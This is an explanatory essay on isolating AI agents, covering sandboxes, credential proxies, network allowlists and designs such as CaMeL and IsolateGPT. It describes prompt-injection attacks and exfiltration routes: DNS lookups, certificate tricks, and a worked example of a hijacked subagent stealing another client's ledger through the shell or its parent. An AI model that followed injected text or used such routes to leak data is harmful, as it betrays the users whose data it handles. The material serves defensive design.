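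Within a session, file lists determine what commands can read and write. Developers generally restrict writing more tightly than reading. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warned that the default still let commands read private login keys and cloud credentials. Users can block reads from their home directory but allow them from the current project within it, because the rule for the narrower path takes priority.

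Broad read access is convenient because programs need libraries and settings from all over the disk. It is also fairly safe as long as no data can leave the machine. But a command that can read a private key and reach even one website an attacker controls can send the key there without changing any file.

A command with write access can use it to gain wider access later. Claude Code lets users turn off the file restrictions while keeping the network ones, but a command could then change a startup script or Claude Code's settings and run with fewer restrictions next time. Claude Code therefore ignores this switch in a project's settings files, so a downloaded repository can't turn off the file restrictions for the person who opens it.

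The lists also need narrow entries. The sample configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which describes how OpenAI uses Codex internally, makes the user's whole development directory writable. The user doesn't have to add each project separately, but an agent working on one project can damage all the others.

Even a narrow list leaves the files on it exposed. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of actual or demonstrated harm and found that 42% involved files outside the project, so more than half presumably concerned only files the agent was supposed to work on. They propose YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them and lets the agent inspect and undo its own steps. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks,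 agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less input from the user. Holding back changes can't undo a leak, though, because the recipient already has the information.

### Credentials the agent never sees

An agent that uses an online service needs to prove who it is working for, usually with a secret key. If the key is in the sandbox, every program there can copy it, and anyone who gets a copy can use it long after the session ends.

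A credential proxy keeps the key outside. Vercel's version works in four steps:

1. A program in the sandbox sends an encrypted request without the key.
2. A firewall on the host intercepts the request and decrypts it. It can do so because Vercel has installed a certificate for this firewall in the sandbox, and programs there trust it.
3. The firewall checks the destination and, if the operator has set further conditions, the path and the type of request. It then adds the key.
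4. It opens a new encrypted connection to the service and forwards the request.

Each sandbox has its own certificate, which Vercel discards when the sandbox stops. Cloudflare (2026), another cloud company, does something similar and also keeps the certificate's private key outside the sandbox. Operators on Cloudflare can replace a service's key at any time, and the next request uses the new one.

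The proxy keeps an agent from stealing the key, but a manipulated agent can still misuse it by making any request for which the proxy adds the key. An operator can reduce the damage by using a key that permits only a few operations, or by setting conditions for when the proxy adds the key. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that a request that doesn't meet these conditions still reaches the service, but without the key. To block such requests, the operator has to add a final rule that rejects everything else.

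A proxy that holds API keys outside the sandbox must also keep checking where each key may go. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and uses such a proxy. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0 didn't properly enforce the destinations a developer had approved. The microVM kept the keys out of the sandbox as intended, but after a change to a third-party agent kit, the proxy could send them to new destinations without asking the developer again (CVE-2026-136998). The flaw affected 13 service integrations, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026.

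### Limits on outgoing traffic

Tuttle (2026), writing for Vercel in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, says that a microVM by itself "cannot stop the code from exfiltrating data". An agent that can read private files and contact any server can leak those files without escaping the sandbox. Vercel sells the firewall he describes, but the point applies to every kind of sandbox. Vercel still allows all outgoing traffic by default, which lets users install packages without any setup.

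Blocking all network access is the safest rule, but it is impractical for many tasks. A common compromise is to allow a short list of domains and block the rest. The list can also change during a task. Tuttle suggests letting a sandbox contact a package registry during setup, then removing that access before any agent-written code runs.

Claude Code and Vercel both filter network traffic by the requested host name. This name is visible at the start of an encrypted connection, so the filter doesn't need to decrypt anything, which is faster and more private. But the filter can't see the rest of the request. Many websites share servers, and some servers accept a connection under one site's name and then deliver a request for another. Vercel acknowledges this limit and advises operators to permit specific host names that have dedicated servers. For domains where that isn't possible, its firewall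 can decrypt the request and correct the host name inside.

A program can send data out of a sandbox by looking up a domain's address, because it can put the data in the domain name and the request eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter had a sandbox mode advertised as having no network access, but it still permitted such lookups. The security company BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). Amazon considered the behaviour intended and directed customers to a different mode for complete isolation. That answer is hard to reconcile with the description "no network access", since a customer who read it had no reason to look for a stricter mode. Vercel blocks lookups when an operator denies all traffic and filters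 them when the operator sets a list of domains, but it leaves them unrestricted under a rule that permits only numerical address ranges.

In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel's filtering that a better list of domains might not fix. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw involves the certificates computers exchange to set up an encrypted connection. When an approved server checks a specially made certificate, it can end up contacting another server, and that contact can carry data from the sandbox. The sandbox communicates only with the approved server, so its firewall detects no violation.

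AIR's co-founder said Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel had not responded to Smalley by 13 October, and AIR knew of no attacks that used the flaw. A firewall that decrypts every connection and opens its own connection to the approved server would presumably keep the sandbox's certificate from reaching that server. Vercel does this only for domains with special rules, because it slows connections and lets the firewall read everything the customer sends.

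An allowlist can restrict which servers a sandbox contacts directly, but not what those servers do with the data they receive. The safest entries are therefore services that store or forward very little. A list containing only an accounting service protects far more than one that includes a code-sharing site, where anyone can open an account and collect what the agent uploads.

### Isolating tools and contexts from each other

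All these controls treat an agent as one unit. The model still reads text from every tool in a single conversation, so text from one tool can affect how the agent uses another. A ride-hailing app's description could, for instance, include an instruction to overstate a competitor's fares.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) gives each app its own model, conversation and memory. A trusted hub receives the user's request and selects the app to handle it. Apps can't read each other's conversations. An app that needs another's help sends a message in a fixed format through the hub, which can ask the user for permission. A malicious ride-hailing app, for example, could then misstate only its own fares. The researchers report no loss of functionality, and for three-quarters of the queries they tested, isolation increased the running time by less than 30%.

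IsolateGPT's hub still plans its work using text that the apps supply. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated attacks in which a malicious app influenced the plan or disrupted its execution. The system it proposes makes an abstract plan from the user's request alone before choosing apps to carry it out.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies the same idea to all the data an agent reads. Its system, CaMeL, uses two models. The first writes a short program to fulfil the user's request without seeing the contents of emails or web pages. The second extracts information from untrusted text but can't call any tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

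Suppose a user asks the agent to email a document to the address in Bob's last message. Hostile text in that message might make the second model extract the wrong address, but it can't add a new step to the program. The code still records that the address came from the message, so a policy can block sending a confidential document there.

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks with prompt injections, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It used nearly three times as many tokens (the units in which providers charge for text). The seven-point drop seems small given that CaMeL's guarantees don't depend on a model's judgement. A more serious limitation is that the first model must plan without seeing the data, so tasks such as "do whatever this email asks" don't fit the design.

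Jing and colleagues group CaMeL with several later proposals, including AgentVisor, that enforce boundaries in software. They expect divided memory and separate privileges to stay effective longer than filters for suspicious text. These designs complement a sandbox, because CaMeL restricts which tool calls an agent makes, while a sandbox restricts what a call can do if the tool has a flaw.

### A parent, two clients and a browser

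Suppose a bookkeeper uses an agent to prepare tax reports for two clients, Alder and Birch. The parent agent starts one subagent for each client, and a browser looks up current tax rates. Each subagent has its own microVM, which the software deletes after the job. Their rights could look like this:

| | Files | Network | Credentials | Session rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Both clients' folders | Accounting service, browser | Proxy can add either client's key | Start and stop both subagents, receive their results |
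| Alder subagent | Alder's folder | Accounting service, browser | Proxy adds Alder's key | Own session only |
| Birch subagent | Birch's folder | Accounting service, browser | Proxy adds Birch's key | Own session only |
| Browser | Temporary folder | Tax authority's website | None | None |

The parent has broad rights because the subagents inherit their sandboxes from it, so it needs every right that either of them has. The browser runs outside the subagents' microVMs and takes requests from them, so it could become a confused deputy. For that reason, it has no logins and no access to client files. Each subagent gets a separate copy of the browser so that one can't leave data in a cookie or cached page for the other to find.

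Now suppose an invoice in Alder's folder contains hostile text, and the Alder subagent follows it. The text asks for Birch's ledger, `/clients/birch/ledger.csv`, and wants it sent to an outside server. The subagent could look for the ledger in several places:

| Attempt | What refuses it |
|---|---|
| Open the ledger with the file tool | The tool resolves the path and finds that it is outside Alder's folder |
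| Read it with a shell command | The microVM doesn't contain Birch's folder |
| Read the Birch subagent's transcript | The session tool permits only the caller's own session |
| Open the ledger in the browser | The browser tool accepts only web addresses, and its container has no client files |
| Request it from the accounting service | The proxy adds Alder's key, and the service checks which client owns the ledger |

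Shell commands bypass the file tool. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a restriction on built-in tools didn't cover the shell.

Suppose the bookkeeper had shared the whole `/clients` directory with both microVMs because that was quicker to set up. The shell command would then succeed, giving the Alder subagent Birch's ledger. The firewall would still block a connection to the outside server, which isn't on the list. The subagent might instead upload the ledger to the accounting service with a key supplied by the attacker, much as a malicious file once got Claude Cowork to upload files to a stranger's account. Here the proxy would replace that key with Alder's, so the ledger would end up in Alder's account instead of the attacker's. Alder may then be able to read Birch's figures.

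The browser is a smaller risk. A subagent could type figures from the ledger into the tax authority's search box, and they might remain in the authority's logs. To get the figures, an attacker would need access to those logs or a way to make the authority's server pass data on, as in the flaw AIR found. The bookkeeper could remove this risk by downloading the tax rates before the subagents start and not giving them a browser.

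Even when the directories are set up correctly, a subagent can obtain data it can't access directly by asking its parent for it. Suppose the Alder subagent finishes its job and adds a sentence to its result asking the parent to attach Birch's ledger to Alder's report. The parent is allowed to read the ledger and write to Alder's folder, so no access check blocks the transfer. The only remaining safeguard is the parent's model, which has just read the hostile text alongside a legitimate result.

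The bookkeeper can require each subagent to return a fixed form with a few numbers and a status code. Ordinary code would check the form before the parent's model sees it, so no free text could get through. That works for tax reports but not for tasks whose results are text. For the tax reports, the parent may not need a model at all. A short script could start one session for each client and save the two reports, so no model would have access to both clients' files.
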